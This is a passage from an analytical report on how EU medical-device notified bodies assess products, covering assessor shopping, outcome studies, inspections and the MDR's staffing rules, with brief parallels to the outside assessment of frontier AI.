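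Accounts of the test differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Schouten submitted the file to three notified bodies and received three approvals in principle. In another article, it dated the test to 2014, while The Medical Republic gave 2015. Caroline Fiat, a French member of parliament, wrongly asserted in *Mesures envisagées concernant le contrôle de dispositifs médicaux* that the French agency ANSM had authorised the fictitious device. ANSM was not responsible for certifying devices.

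The French medical technology association SNITEM objected that the net never obtained a CE marking. It told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a newspaper for pharmacists, that Schouten had stopped well before the notified body began its basic checks on whether the file was admissible. SNITEM's director of regulatory affairs argued that if Schouten had continued, the file would not have survived the first five minutes of the first audit.

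SNITEM is right about the certificate and probably right about the audit, since an auditor would likely question a production line for fruit packaging. The mandarin net is therefore weaker evidence than the hip, which passed a design review. The net case shows that officials who had a report in front of them either did not notice that its evidence was worthless or did not think they should raise the problem at a first meeting.

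The test's influence was much greater than its weight as evidence. Lenzer (2018) reported in the BMJ that it inspired the Implant Files. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) led this year-long investigation of medical devices by 252 journalists in 36 countries, which was published in November 2018. In *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety*, the ICIJ noted that most notified bodies are exempt from public-records laws.

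The Implant Files also covered devices that had actually been certified. Nanostim, a leadless pacemaker made by the American company St. Jude Medical, went on sale in Europe after tests on 33 patients over 90 days and on 30 sheep. Doctors later found that six of 147 patients in a European trial had suffered a perforated heart muscle, and two had died. The batteries of other units then failed early. The ICIJ also obtained a March 2016 email between senior German and Danish health officials, who estimated that regulators had no clinical data for 90 per cent of the highest-risk devices because assessors had considered them similar enough to existing products. If the estimate is roughly correct, most of the highest-risk devices were approved on the same kind of claim that Schouten's dossier made falsely.

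Team-NB answered in its *Team NB Statement* (2018) that very few of the hundreds of thousands of devices in use gave cause for concern. A later Dutch study of real meshes is consistent with this. At the health inspectorate's request, the public health institute RIVM tested pelvic-floor meshes of the kinds that doctors had implanted in the Netherlands in 2018. *Bekkenbodemmatjes. Laboratoriumanalyse voor markttoezicht* (2023) reported no results suggesting that they were unsafe for patients. Manufacturers can make decent products even when notified bodies check them poorly. However, laboratory tests cannot show how a mesh performs after years in the body, which requires the outcome studies in the next section.

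### Ways of shopping

Notified-body shopping covers several practices, some of them ordinary commerce. The mildest is asking several bodies for quotations. The 2012 reporters easily obtained quotations ranging from €2,750 to €50,000, excluding annual checks. Part of this range may reflect differences in what each quotation included. But assessment mainly requires skilled people's time, and it is difficult to see how a body could examine a hip replacement properly for €2,750.

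Notified bodies also competed on speed and on promised success rates. Manufacturers have good reasons to want a quick answer, since every month of delay loses them sales and keeps a possibly useful device from patients. A fast body may be well staffed or may skip steps, and an outsider cannot tell which. Manufacturers with weak files have the most to gain from finding a body that skips steps.

Manufacturers also had reason to compare notified bodies because their judgements differed. In *Medical Implants* (2012), the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ told a British parliamentary inquiry into implant regulation that clinical data were lacking before sale and that the law left too much to the notified body's discretion. A reader who responded to the BMJ's article *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012) wrote that three German bodies with TÜV in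 their names were competitors and followed quite different policies on clinical data. The reader gave no evidence for this, but an employee of a notified body had told the undercover reporters much the same about notified bodies in general.

A manufacturer could also look for a country whose designating authority supervised its notified bodies less closely, and the certificate would be just as valid. It mattered outside Europe too. The Medical Republic cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the high-risk devices approved in Australia had undergone their conformity assessment in the EU. Government inspectors later found large differences in supervision, described below. The undercover reporters showed that a Chinese company could easily reach a body in Slovakia through an agent in Hong Kong, but they did not establish why real clients chose that route.

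The most troubling form is moving to another body after a refusal, and it has the least evidence. To count such moves, a researcher would need to match the devices that one body refused with those that another certified. In 2018, reporters from the French newspaper Le Monde asked LNE/G-MED, France's only medical-device notified body, for its records, including refusals. In October 2020 a Paris tribunal ordered it to list the devices it had certified but let it withhold the refusals as confidential business information, according to ICIJ's *Implant Files reporters win partial release of medical device information in France*. Le Monde's lawyer said the ruling prevented journalists from investigating manufacturers who were refused in France, obtained a certificate elsewhere in Europe and then sold the device in France. The case later went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative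 court.

The frequency of shopping under the MDD is therefore largely unknown. Asking for several quotations was easy and probably routine, but nobody appears to have published a reliable rate for how often manufacturers moved to another body after a refusal. If refusals were as rare as the bodies' own staff suggested, few manufacturers would have needed to move, though refusals may have been rare because the bodies feared losing clients. Even a few lenient bodies could matter a great deal if the worst applicants all went to them, and economic theory can make this effect precise.

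### What Article 53 changes

Early proposals for EU reform centred on a single European regulator for devices, similar to the European Medicines Agency, but industry groups and many member states opposed it. Bowers and Cohen (2018), in *How lobbying blocked European safety checks for dangerous medical implants*, blame misleading claims by industry lobbyists for the failure of more fundamental reform. The MDR kept the system of competing notified bodies paid by their clients, and added rules on how manufacturers may move between them.

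Article 53 of the MDR also requires a manufacturer applying to a new notified body to declare any earlier withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal. Notified bodies have built this into their procedures. TÜV Nord's *Beschreibung des Konformitätsbewertungsverfahrens* (2024), for example, deals with refused and discontinued applications before the body plans its assessment.

The duty to disclose is the more useful addition, because the MDD already restricted parallel applications. A second assessor who knows that another refused a hip implant because of its ion levels will check them. If the second assessor approves the implant anyway and it harms patients, the earlier refusal will be on file, and a court may ask why the body ignored it.

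The second body can still certify the device after a refusal is disclosed, and sometimes it should, because the first body may have been wrong. Article 53 also doesn't require manufacturers to give reasons for withdrawing an application. A manufacturer that expects a refusal can withdraw before the decision and tell the next body, often truthfully, that the first one was slow.

The larger gap is that Article 53 covers applications but not requests for quotations. A manufacturer can still ask a dozen bodies what clinical data they expect and apply only to the least demanding. The 2012 reporters learned most of what they wanted to know at the inquiry stage, and a manufacturer today could do the same and have nothing to disclose. It also remains legal to choose a body for its price, speed or home country.

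Regulators can instead reduce the benefit of shopping around by making notified bodies more alike. In May 2026 the European Commission adopted an implementing regulation with uniform requirements for how notified bodies manage quality and carry out conformity assessments, according to a list of current rules from the testing and certification group Normec. Uniform procedures should narrow the differences in what the bodies ask manufacturers for, but they will do less about differences in how well staff understand the answers.

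A rule like Article 53 would be harder to apply to frontier AI wherever outside assessment is voluntary. A developer could approach several assessors and hire the most lenient without making a formal application, or end an engagement early without receiving a refusal. To work, a disclosure duty would have to begin with the first exchange of information about a specific model and cover abandoned assessments as well as completed ones.

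## Outcome studies: how devices certified in Europe fared

The undercover reporters never sold their hip or their mesh, so nobody could learn how patients would have fared. For devices that did go on sale, researchers have counted the safety alerts that followed, looked for the trials that supported certification, and estimated what patients gained or lost by getting devices early.

### Safety alerts and recalls

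Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received CE marking between 2005 and 2010. They searched regulators' databases for any safety alert or recall up to January 2016. The United States approved 77 of the devices first. The other 232 were certified in Europe first, and 103 of those had no American approval.

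Of the devices that reached Europe first, 62 (27 per cent) later had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14 per cent) of those that reached the United States first. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for time, medical field, regulatory pathway, company size, and whether a device had approval only in Europe. This gave a hazard ratio of 2.9, meaning that at any given time after approval, a Europe-first device was about 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall as a comparable US-first device. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 6.2), partly because only 11 US-first devices had an alert or recall. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

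The researchers also looked for the pivotal trial, the main study of whether a device works, and found published results for 37 of the 75 devices they classed as major innovations. A year after approval, 7 per cent had published results, and after five years 37 per cent had, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*.

These differences are large, but notified bodies' mistakes are only one possible cause. Hwang and colleagues suggest that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. Europe's median lead was 36.3 months for devices that needed full premarket approval from the FDA, and one month for those that the FDA cleared because they resembled a device already on sale. During a three-year lead, European patients may be the first to encounter a fault that American patients would encounter only in a trial,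 if at all. Even when such a fault harms patients, a competent assessor who followed the European rules might have approved the device on the same date.

The mix of devices may also differ. A manufacturer with an unusual or doubtful product has good reason to try the easier market first and may never apply in the other. Adjusting for medical field and company size removes only part of this difference, because two heart valves from companies of the same size can carry different risks.

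### What a recall measures

Four years earlier, Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, searched for every empirical study of how the American and European systems performed. They found 20 studies and reports, 19 of which dealt with the FDA, alone or alongside Europe. They concluded that it was unclear which system gave patients better results.

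One of the 20, a consultants' report for an industry association, estimated that Europe had about 105 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009, roughly as many as the United States. The consultants had public notices from only a few countries and multiplied their count by 1.66 to cover the rest. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that the two systems may have different thresholds for a recall. Europe had also approved more devices, so an equal number of recalls would mean a lower rate per device. Hwang and colleagues later found the contrary in their narrower sample.

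A country that monitors devices closely will also record more recalls than one that does not, even if its devices are equally safe. In the United Kingdom, manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so the increase probably reflects better reporting. In the United States, the FDA collected 679 reports about one defibrillator lead, the Sprint Fidelis, without identifying the specific problem before the 2007 recall. PIP's implants contained the wrong gel for years before the first recall, and would have counted as safe for most of that time.

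Strict review does not guarantee a low recall rate either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved through its most demanding route between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35 per cent had undergone a serious recall. The researchers found few consistent links between recalls and the evidence before approval, although the most serious recalls were more common among devices whose pivotal study had no control group. The 35 per cent figure is not comparable with Hwang's 14 per cent, because the devices, years and definitions of a recall differ.

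### The trials behind the certificates

Counting trials avoids some of these difficulties, since a paper's publication date doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. The European Commission funded a consortium called CORE-MD (Coordinating Research and Evidence for Medical Devices) to find out what studies existed for high-risk devices and to recommend better studies.

*Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (Siontis, Coles and colleagues, 2023) covers 71 devices of seven types, including artificial heart valves and leadless pacemakers. The researchers searched for prospective studies, those planned before the patients enrolled, from 2000 to 2021. They found no prospective studies for 21 of the devices, and no randomised trial published before CE marking for any of the 71. Studies published before CE marking had a median of 31 patients, compared with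 135 for those published afterwards.

Lübbeke, Combescure and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical investigations to evaluate high-risk orthopaedic devices*, randomly selected 30 hip and knee implants from lists of about 400. They could date the CE marking of 28, and every paper on those 28 was published after the marking, a median of nine years later. They found no papers on eight of the 30. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, combined these results with a third review, of diabetes devices.

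| Field | Devices | Studies | Randomised trials | Published before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 71 | 308 | 19% | 9% |
| Hip and knee | 30 | 151 | 9% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 13 | 182 | 29% | 18% |

The large trials of Absorb, a coronary scaffold designed to dissolve in the artery, came after it went on sale. Siontis and colleagues identified ten randomised trials that stopped early, and seven of them tested Absorb. Its manufacturer withdrew it over safety and performance concerns, including a higher risk of blood clots. A large and long enough trial before sale might have revealed the problem.

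Manufacturers may have given notified bodies trials that they never published, so the lack of early papers does not show that most of these devices were approved without clinical data. Siontis and colleagues could not check, because the files are confidential. Early papers were also lacking in the United States. The FDA had cleared or approved 16 of the 30 hip and knee implants, and the first paper on these typically appeared five years after its decision. Even in the FDA's most demanding route, only 27 per cent of the 123 studies behind cardiovascular approvals from 2000 to 2007 were randomised, according to a study that Kramer and colleagues reviewed.

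Researchers have tried to work around the confidentiality by using files from health insurers, who also need evidence before they pay for a device. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, used Austrian assessments from around the time of CE marking as a substitute for the evidence the notified bodies had seen. Of the 27 European-approved devices in their sample, only seven also had American approval. Insurers' files are a reasonable guide to the available evidence, but they don't show which weaknesses a notified body noticed or what it asked the manufacturer to do about them.

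The MDD required a manufacturer to show that a device was safe and performed as intended, but it set few specific requirements for clinical testing. The FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, which for high-risk devices often meant a large trial. A notified body that accepted a heart valve on data from 31 patients may therefore have applied European law correctly. Even the MDR requires "sufficient" clinical evidence without defining it, as Fraser and colleagues point out, and the ban on advice prevents notified bodies from telling a manufacturer in advance which study design they would accept.

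### What patients lose by waiting

Hwang and colleagues counted problems with devices on sale, but not the harm to patients who had to wait for a device that would have helped them. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2019) tries to weigh the two against each other. It covers coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold a narrowed artery open, from 2004 to 2013.

European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. In return, Americans had better evidence. Among stents with published trials, the typical one entering the American market had gone through trials with a total of 1,313 patients, compared with 280 in Europe. If one patient in ten needs a repeat procedure, a study of 280 patients measures that rate with a margin of error of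 about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for a study of 1,313. Recruiting the extra patients accounted for most of the additional time.

To find out whether doctors valued the extra information, Grennan and Town used monthly records of stent prices and use from 416 European and 372 American hospitals. They mainly compared stents used in Europe that were then in American trials with those that were not. Uncertainty about quality was similar for the two groups at first. Over time, doctors used the stents in American trials more, and usage became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trial results. Neither change occurred with the other stents, so European doctors apparently learned very little from everyday use.

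Grennan and Town then built a model in which doctors dislike uncertainty about a stent's quality. Longer trials reduce that uncertainty but delay stents and cost manufacturers money, which keeps some products off the market. They estimated demand from the hospital records and calculated total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and manufacturers, for trials of different lengths. Surplus was highest when trials before sale lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. They could not statistically distinguish this optimum from American policy. More testing could have raised European surplus by as much as 3 to 7 per cent.

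This supports stricter testing for stents, but the case is weaker than it might seem from the recall figures, because delayed access and a smaller choice of stents offset part of the gain. Europe also benefited from trials run for the American market. In the model, European welfare from stents would have fallen by 6.4 per cent if the United States had required as little testing as Europe did. If doctors could learn as much from follow-up after sale as from trials, at no extra cost, welfare would rise by 15 to 18 per cent, though Grennan and Town present this as an extreme case.

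The estimates depend on the model and come from one kind of product, stents. Heart specialists follow trial results closely and can switch to another stent within weeks, whereas a woman with a breast implant cannot easily act on new evidence. Grennan and Town say they could not evaluate safety standards, because both regions required similar information about engineering and manufacturing. They saw no sign that unsafe stents had gone on sale in Europe.

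### A weak standard or a weak assessor

The share of unsafe devices stopped is the share that fail the legal standard multiplied by the share of those that the notified body detects. If half of unsafe devices get through, the standard may exclude all of them while the notified body misses half, or the standard may permit half while the notified body catches all the others. Patients fare the same in both cases, but better-trained staff would help only in the first.

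Hwang and colleagues compared Europe with America, which differed in both the standard and the assessor. The CORE-MD reviews mostly concern the evidence that manufacturers produced, which depends heavily on what the law demanded. Grennan and Town varied the length of testing in their model, so they examined the standard. None of these studies measured *d*. The British and Dutch undercover tests came closer, since the reporters knew what was wrong with the file, but those tests involved only a few notified bodies.

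Researchers would have to hold the standard constant and compare notified bodies with one another to isolate the assessor's skill. *Europeans are left to their own devices*, an article in the BMJ, gives reason to expect differences. It reports that participants at a meeting at the British regulator noted that some European bodies had only two or three staff and might be working to different standards. For hip implants, a researcher would need to know which body certified each model, how many patients received it and how many needed another operation. Even then, if manufacturers with weak products seek out a lenient body, its devices will fail more often partly because of who applied. Researchers would need the original files, including those of refused devices, to correct for this.

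Little of this is public. Lübbeke and colleagues had to assemble their own lists because no complete list of CE-marked devices existed. Heneghan, the Oxford professor behind the mandarin-net dossier, and his colleagues had earlier asked manufacturers about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain, requesting the name of the approving body and the clinical data, among other things. Only four manufacturers supplied the information, according to Kramer and colleagues. One notified body replied to a similar request that it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and regarded the clinical data as commercially sensitive, according to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*.

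Patient registries are the most promising source of outcomes because hospitals report operations to them by type of implant, but their quality varies. In *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries*, 16 of the 26 orthopaedic registries reported how completely they captured patients or procedures, while none of the 20 cardiovascular registries did. The notified body's number accompanies the CE marking, so registries could in principle record it, but no public dataset appears to link patients' outcomes to the body that certified their device. The MDR provides for public summaries of the safety and performance of new high-risk devices, which should reveal more of the evidence behind a certificate but will not include devices that a body refused.

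Independent experts could reassess a random sample of files under the same legal standard and count the faults that the notified body missed. This would be cheaper than following devices for years, though it would require access to confidential files. It would also measure the body's skill more directly than surveys of staff numbers and workload.

For frontier AI, reassessment may be the only practical way to check assessors' work. Hwang and colleagues had 309 devices and could still only estimate that the risk was between 1.4 and 6.2 times as high. Developers release far fewer frontier models, and several assessors may share the work on each, so comparing incident rates by assessor would take many years. A second team could instead repeat an assessment on the same version of a model, with the same access and against the same written standard, provided that the first assessor had recorded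 all three.

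## Inspections and surveys: what happened when staffing rules were raised

Inspectors can learn who works at a notified body and what those people are qualified to judge, which recall figures cannot reveal. After the PIP scandal, officials from several countries began to inspect notified bodies together, and they found weaknesses. The EU then wrote much stricter staffing rules into the MDR. The years since 2017 show the difficulties of raising the requirements for a whole profession at once.

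### Joint inspections after PIP

Until 2013, each designating authority judged its own country's notified bodies alone. After the scandal, the Commission and the member states agreed on a plan of measures that needed no new law, including joint inspections in which experts from the Commission and other member states accompanied the home authority. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*, a progress report of June 2014, attributes the length of the fraud to the lack of laboratory tests and surprise audits.

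According to the European Commission, these teams carried out 25 inspections in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. The number of inspections was about a third of the number of notified bodies operating in 2012, which was 78. The inspections were carried out under a voluntary agreement with countries and notified bodies, so the results may make the system look better than it was if the weakest bodies did not take part.

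Even so, the teams found problems with staff. Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments*, a trade-press report, states that a number of bodies could not produce enough evidence that their assessors had suitable qualifications and experience. The assessors may still have been competent, because a body may just keep poor personnel files. But Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, found much the same when it audited its own members. Clinica's *TEAM-NB self-auditing scheme shows areas of challenge for EU notified bodies* reports that more than half of the faults concerned the qualification of assessors or their assignment to particular jobs. Team-NB's agreement with the official inspectors is more convincing because an association has little reason to exaggerate its members' faults. Assignment matters as much as qualification, because a body can employ an excellent cardiac engineer and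 still assign that engineer to assess hip implants.

In September 2013, the Commission made joint assessment compulsory through Implementing Regulation 920/2013. A designating authority could no longer designate a body for medical devices without a visit by a joint team. In the same regulation, the Commission explained what the MDD's brief criteria on staff and competence meant in practice. By April 2014, the teams had completed five compulsory assessments, one of which led to a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*.

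The later fall in numbers was larger. In October 2025, 51 bodies held a designation under the MDR. Six of them had never held one under the old directives, so at most 45 of the 78 bodies that existed in 2012 had made the transition under their own names. Not all the others failed an inspection. British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU, some bodies merged, and others decided that the new requirements were not worth the expense. The bodies that did obtain an MDR designation were granted 92 per cent of the device categories they had asked for, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025).

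The manufacturers' association Eucomed (2014) said the reforms were "already yielding tangible results". Industry groups were resisting a central regulator for Europe at the time, and their case was stronger if the existing system seemed able to fix its own problems.

### Surprise visits become policy

In Recommendation 2013/473, issued on the same day as the new regulation, the Commission asked notified bodies to visit every manufacturer without warning at least once every three years, and more often if its devices were high-risk or had often failed to meet the rules. At least two auditors were to spend at least a day on site and check a recently made device, preferably taken from the production line, against the approved design. Manufacturers had to accept such visits in their contracts and pay for them.

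The Commission also asked auditors to compare the amount of crucial raw material a manufacturer had bought or made with the number of finished products. TÜV Rheinland's auditors never made this comparison at PIP, where it could have exposed the missing gel.

Recommendations are not binding, although designating authorities could ask a notified body why it had ignored one. The MDR made surprise visits a legal duty but lowered their minimum frequency from once every three years to once every five. PIP used its unapproved gel for about seven and a half years. In that time, a three-year interval would have guaranteed at least two surprise visits, and a five-year interval at least one.

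### The staffing rules of the MDR

The MDD required staff to have sound training and adequate experience and left the rest to judgement. Annex VII of the MDR specifies the prior experience each kind of assessor must have.

A product reviewer, who examines the design file, needs a degree or equivalent qualification in a relevant subject such as medicine, pharmacy or engineering, and four years of professional experience with healthcare products or in related work. Two of those years must be in the design, manufacture, testing or use of the technology under review, or in the related science. A site auditor also needs four years' experience, two of them in quality management. Both must know the relevant law, standards and methods of risk management. The notified body must document how it authorised each person for each type of device.

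A notified body must have clinical experts permanently available and, where possible, employ them itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR's counterpart for laboratory tests, contains the same requirement. These clinicians must be able to challenge a manufacturer's data scientifically, recognise when they need a specialist, and judge the specialist's opinion. These requirements address a weakness that the undercover reporters found in 2012.

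A notified body may hire outside experts for parts of a review or audit, but it may not subcontract the whole of either. It must keep enough competence in each product area to lead the assessment itself, and its own employees must make the final decision on a certificate. TÜV Rheinland had relied heavily on a sister company for its PIP audits.

To prevent conflicts of interest, Annex VII also bars a notified body from designing, making or selling the devices it assesses, in addition to the ban on advising clients. To limit familiarity, another part of the MDR bars lead auditors, as a general principle, from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. These rules limit personal ties, but manufacturers still pay the bodies that assess them.

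Most of the requirements concern credentials, such as degrees and career histories, which an authority can verify from a file. To find out how often a reviewer misses something, it would have to plant faults or repeat assessments. Four years of relevant work probably makes a reviewer more likely to catch problems, but nobody has measured by how much. A similar rule for frontier AI could exclude almost everyone who had not worked for a developer, because few other employers can offer years of experience with the most capable models.

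### The queue

Every existing notified body had to apply again under the MDR's stricter rules and pass a joint assessment before it could issue certificates under the new law. Manufacturers then had to bring both their existing and new devices to those bodies.

According to the Commission's evaluation, designation took an average of 1,041 days, nearly three years. The most recent successful applicant took 745 days. Most of the faults assessors raised concerned processes and resources, including staff. The slowest step was the on-site check of a body's plan for correcting its faults, which took a median of 245 days. The next slowest was the wait between the joint team's opinion on that plan and the national authority's decision, with a median of 197 days. Neither step involved the joint team. The Commission supplies some of that team's experts, so it has an interest in attributing the delay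 to others, but the dates are on record.

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies | 78 (2012, old directives) | 51 (October 2025, MDR) |
| Time to designate a body under the MDR | 1,041 days (average) | 745 days (latest case) |
| Certificates | 25,034 (old directives) | 10,554 (MDR, by October 2024) |
| Fee for a full quality-system certificate | €43,417 (client's first) | €48,968 (client's most recent) |
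| Fee for a product certificate | €75,532 (client's first) | €68,309 (client's most recent) |
| Deadline for existing high-risk devices | May 2024 | December 2027 |

By October 2024 manufacturers had filed 28,069 applications under the MDR, and notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates. The difference of about 17,500 includes refused and withdrawn applications as well as those in progress. It also reflects a rush to apply, since only manufacturers that applied by May 2024 could use the extended deadlines. The number of certificates is 42 per cent of the total under the old directives, according to the Commission's own figures, although the Commission describes the two as comparable. The totals are much closer for laboratory tests, at 1,273 certificates against 1,551 earlier.

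A quality-system certificate usually took 6 to 18 months, and a quality-system and product certificate together took 13 to 24. The manufacturer and the notified body each accounted for about half of this time. Surveys of both found this even split, which is more credible because each would gain by blaming the other.

The EU adopted the MDR in 2017, to apply from May 2020, but the pandemic delayed it by a year. In 2023 the EU gave existing devices more time, until the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The European Commission said that notified bodies had too little capacity, manufacturers had not prepared well enough, and patients might otherwise lose critical devices. A hip replacement that a notified body had approved under the MDD could therefore stay on sale under that approval for more than ten years after the EU adopted the stricter law.

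National authorities also granted about 750 exemptions that let manufacturers sell a device without the normal assessment because patients needed it. The exemptions covered a smaller number of devices, since several countries sometimes exempted the same one.

Such a queue would be more damaging in frontier AI, because a developer may release several generations of models in the three years it took to designate a medical-device body. If a government required outside assessment before enough assessors had qualified, it would have to halt releases, grant exemptions or postpone the requirement. Europe granted exemptions and postponed requirements for medical devices.

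### Where the money goes

The first product certificate cost an average of €94,109 in fees for high-risk devices and €59,262 for medium-risk devices. Maintenance added an average of €23,469 a year for a quality-system certificate and €16,571 for a product certificate. At the average of the most recent fees, a manufacturer would pay about €117,000 for both certificates and another €200,000 for five years of maintenance. A notified body that loses a client therefore loses years of maintenance fees as well as the certificate fees.

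Manufacturers reported far higher total costs, averaging €882,988 for their most recent quality-system certificate, including staff time, documents and clinical data. If the two surveys are comparable, the notified body's fee makes up less than 6 per cent of this. Cutting fees would reduce most manufacturers' costs only slightly, and it would leave the bodies with less money for qualified reviewers. The manufacturers' figures should be treated with some caution, however, because only 25 manufacturers reported the cost of a first certificate and 56 the cost of the latest. The apparent 38 per cent increase between the two therefore partly compares different companies.

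Some of the extra money paid for staff. Notified bodies had more than 1,500 full-time equivalents in administrative and support work, which the Commission puts at over 30 per cent of the total. That implies roughly 3,500 full-time equivalents doing assessments, or about 70 per body. Before the reforms, some bodies reportedly had only two or three staff. The average doesn't show how the assessors are distributed, and a body with 70 of them may still have none who understands brain implants.

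### What the surveys can and cannot settle

The staffing figures come from surveys that the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2025) runs with two consultancies for the Commission. All 51 bodies then designated answered the October 2024 round, and all 53 answered the twentieth round (Austrian National Public Health Institute, 2026). These totals include bodies that assess only laboratory tests. A full response removes the risk that only the best-organised bodies reply, but notified bodies still have an interest in making their capacity look sufficient and their delays look like the clients' fault.

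In the same surveys, 71 per cent of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received from manufacturers were incomplete or inaccurate, and 53 per cent said this of more than three-quarters. Shares this high are unlikely to be due to the bodies' self-interest alone. Manufacturers may be careless, or the bodies may disagree about what a complete report contains. Manufacturers complain of such disagreement, but they also gain if the Commission thinks the rules are unclear.

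Fewer than 20 per cent of respondents to the Commission's public consultation thought the new laws had contributed significantly to trust. The consultation was open to anyone, and the Commission warns that people with complaints were more likely to answer. In a separate study of how the system is governed, 71 per cent of notified bodies and consultants saw an increase in trust, compared with 46 per cent of manufacturers, other companies in the supply chain and their associations. Notified bodies and consultants earn more under the new rules, and the companies pay them.

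*Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* (Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 40 bodies on how they had handled high-risk devices between August 2012 and May 2021. The researchers could not compel answers, and 13 bodies replied. Most of the others gave no reason, but four said they were too busy with the MDR, had too many other surveys to complete, or lacked expertise in the subject. The researchers belonged to CORE-MD, the consortium that had reviewed the clinical trials of high-risk devices, and they favoured wider use of conditions on certificates.

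Their results help show how often notified bodies rejected manufacturers, which the undercover tests left open. Eleven bodies together reported about 2,600 certificates and 327 rejections, so roughly one decision in nine went against the manufacturer. One body issued 563 certificates and rejected nothing, while another estimated that it had issued 1,000 and rejected 200. The claim that clients rarely failed may therefore have been true of only some bodies. The body with no rejections may have been lenient, or it may have screened out weak clients before they applied. Some of the 27 bodies that did not reply may also have been embarrassed by their record.

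A notified body that doubts a device can issue a certificate with conditions instead of simply approving or rejecting it. It might, for example, require the manufacturer to enrol every patient in a registry. Dobrzynska and colleagues found that bodies did this for only about 1 per cent of certificates. One body described three such cases in detail. After the follow-up studies, it cancelled one certificate, lifted the restrictions on another and extended the study in the third. Three cases prove little, but they show an assessor changing its mind in response to new evidence, which is discouraged when the only options are approval and rejection.

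Refusals under the MDR are harder to interpret. Of 1,149 refused applications in the Commission's evaluation, 55 per cent concerned devices outside the notified body's designation, 16 per cent were incomplete, and in 13 per cent the manufacturer had classified the product wrongly. In these cases the body turned the manufacturer away before judging whether the device was safe. A body may therefore have a high refusal rate because it covers few technologies rather than because it is strict.

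### Did the reform leave the old problems in place?

The political scientists Jarman, Rozenblum and Huang argued in *Neither Protective nor Harmonized* (2021) that problems of accountability and capacity would outlast the reform. The EU had tightened the rules but still relied on private bodies supervised by national authorities.

Later evidence largely supports them on accountability. National authorities still supervise notified bodies without direct central oversight, and the Commission found that differences in their procedures lead to different results. The BioMed Alliance (2025), which represents medical and research societies, complained that two notified bodies may reach different results on devices of the same type, and that the public cannot find out which bodies have special expertise in rare devices. Patients and doctors still cannot read most of the clinical evidence behind certificates.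 There has been some progress, since 18 of the 20 countries with MDR-designated bodies published a summary of their supervision for 2024.

Later evidence gives less support to the argument about capacity. The Commission concluded that the capacity of MDR-designated bodies had recovered to about its earlier level, and that the number of bodies was no longer a main concern for medical devices. There is still a shortage of specialists, with few bodies designated for some highly complex products, such as powered implants. A body that wants to add a category has to repeat the whole designation procedure, and only three of nine such requests had succeeded by the time of the evaluation. The EU's panels of independent experts can help with the riskiest devices, but they had issued only 31 opinions since their creation.

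The shortage of specialists also affects how easily manufacturers can shop around for a lenient assessor. A manufacturer of a common device can choose among dozens of notified bodies, while the maker of an unusual implant may find only a few, each with a long queue. That leaves less opportunity to shop around, but if one of those bodies closes or stops taking clients, patients may lose the device altogether.

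### Did the rules overshoot?

Manufacturers argue that the EU overcorrected. They say notified bodies now demand new clinical data for products doctors have used safely for decades, and that small companies cannot afford the work. The MDR exempts some well-established technologies from certain requirements, but its list has only 12 entries, and the Commission had not extended it by the time of the evaluation. In a 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, only 52 per cent of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices, which treat rare conditions, to the MDR, and 29 per cent planned to move none.

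This argument is serious because losing a useful device can harm patients, just as a bad device can. Grennan and Town found that Europe had tested too little, but they studied stents, a large market with many similar products. A child who needs an unusual size of implant may have no alternative, and a company that sells 50 of them a year may never recover the cost of a trial.

The evidence that devices have become unavailable is weaker than the complaints suggest. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if stopping could seriously harm patients. The Commission had received 40 notices, about a third of which concerned devices without an alternative. Almost 60 per cent of healthcare professionals reported shortages over three years, but supply-chain problems and low sales also cause shortages. The Commission concluded that it could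 not credibly estimate how far the new laws had reduced availability. Manufacturers' plans to withdraw products are even weaker evidence, because a company lobbying for easier rules has reason to announce them.

Nobody has measured the benefit either. No scandal on the scale of PIP has emerged under the MDR, but most devices are still sold under their old certificates, and PIP's fraud also took years to surface. Authorities now test more than eight times as many product samples as before the new laws applied, which increases the chance of finding a bad device, whoever certified it. Only repeat assessments of the same files could show whether the staffing rules helped.

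### The revision proposed in December 2025

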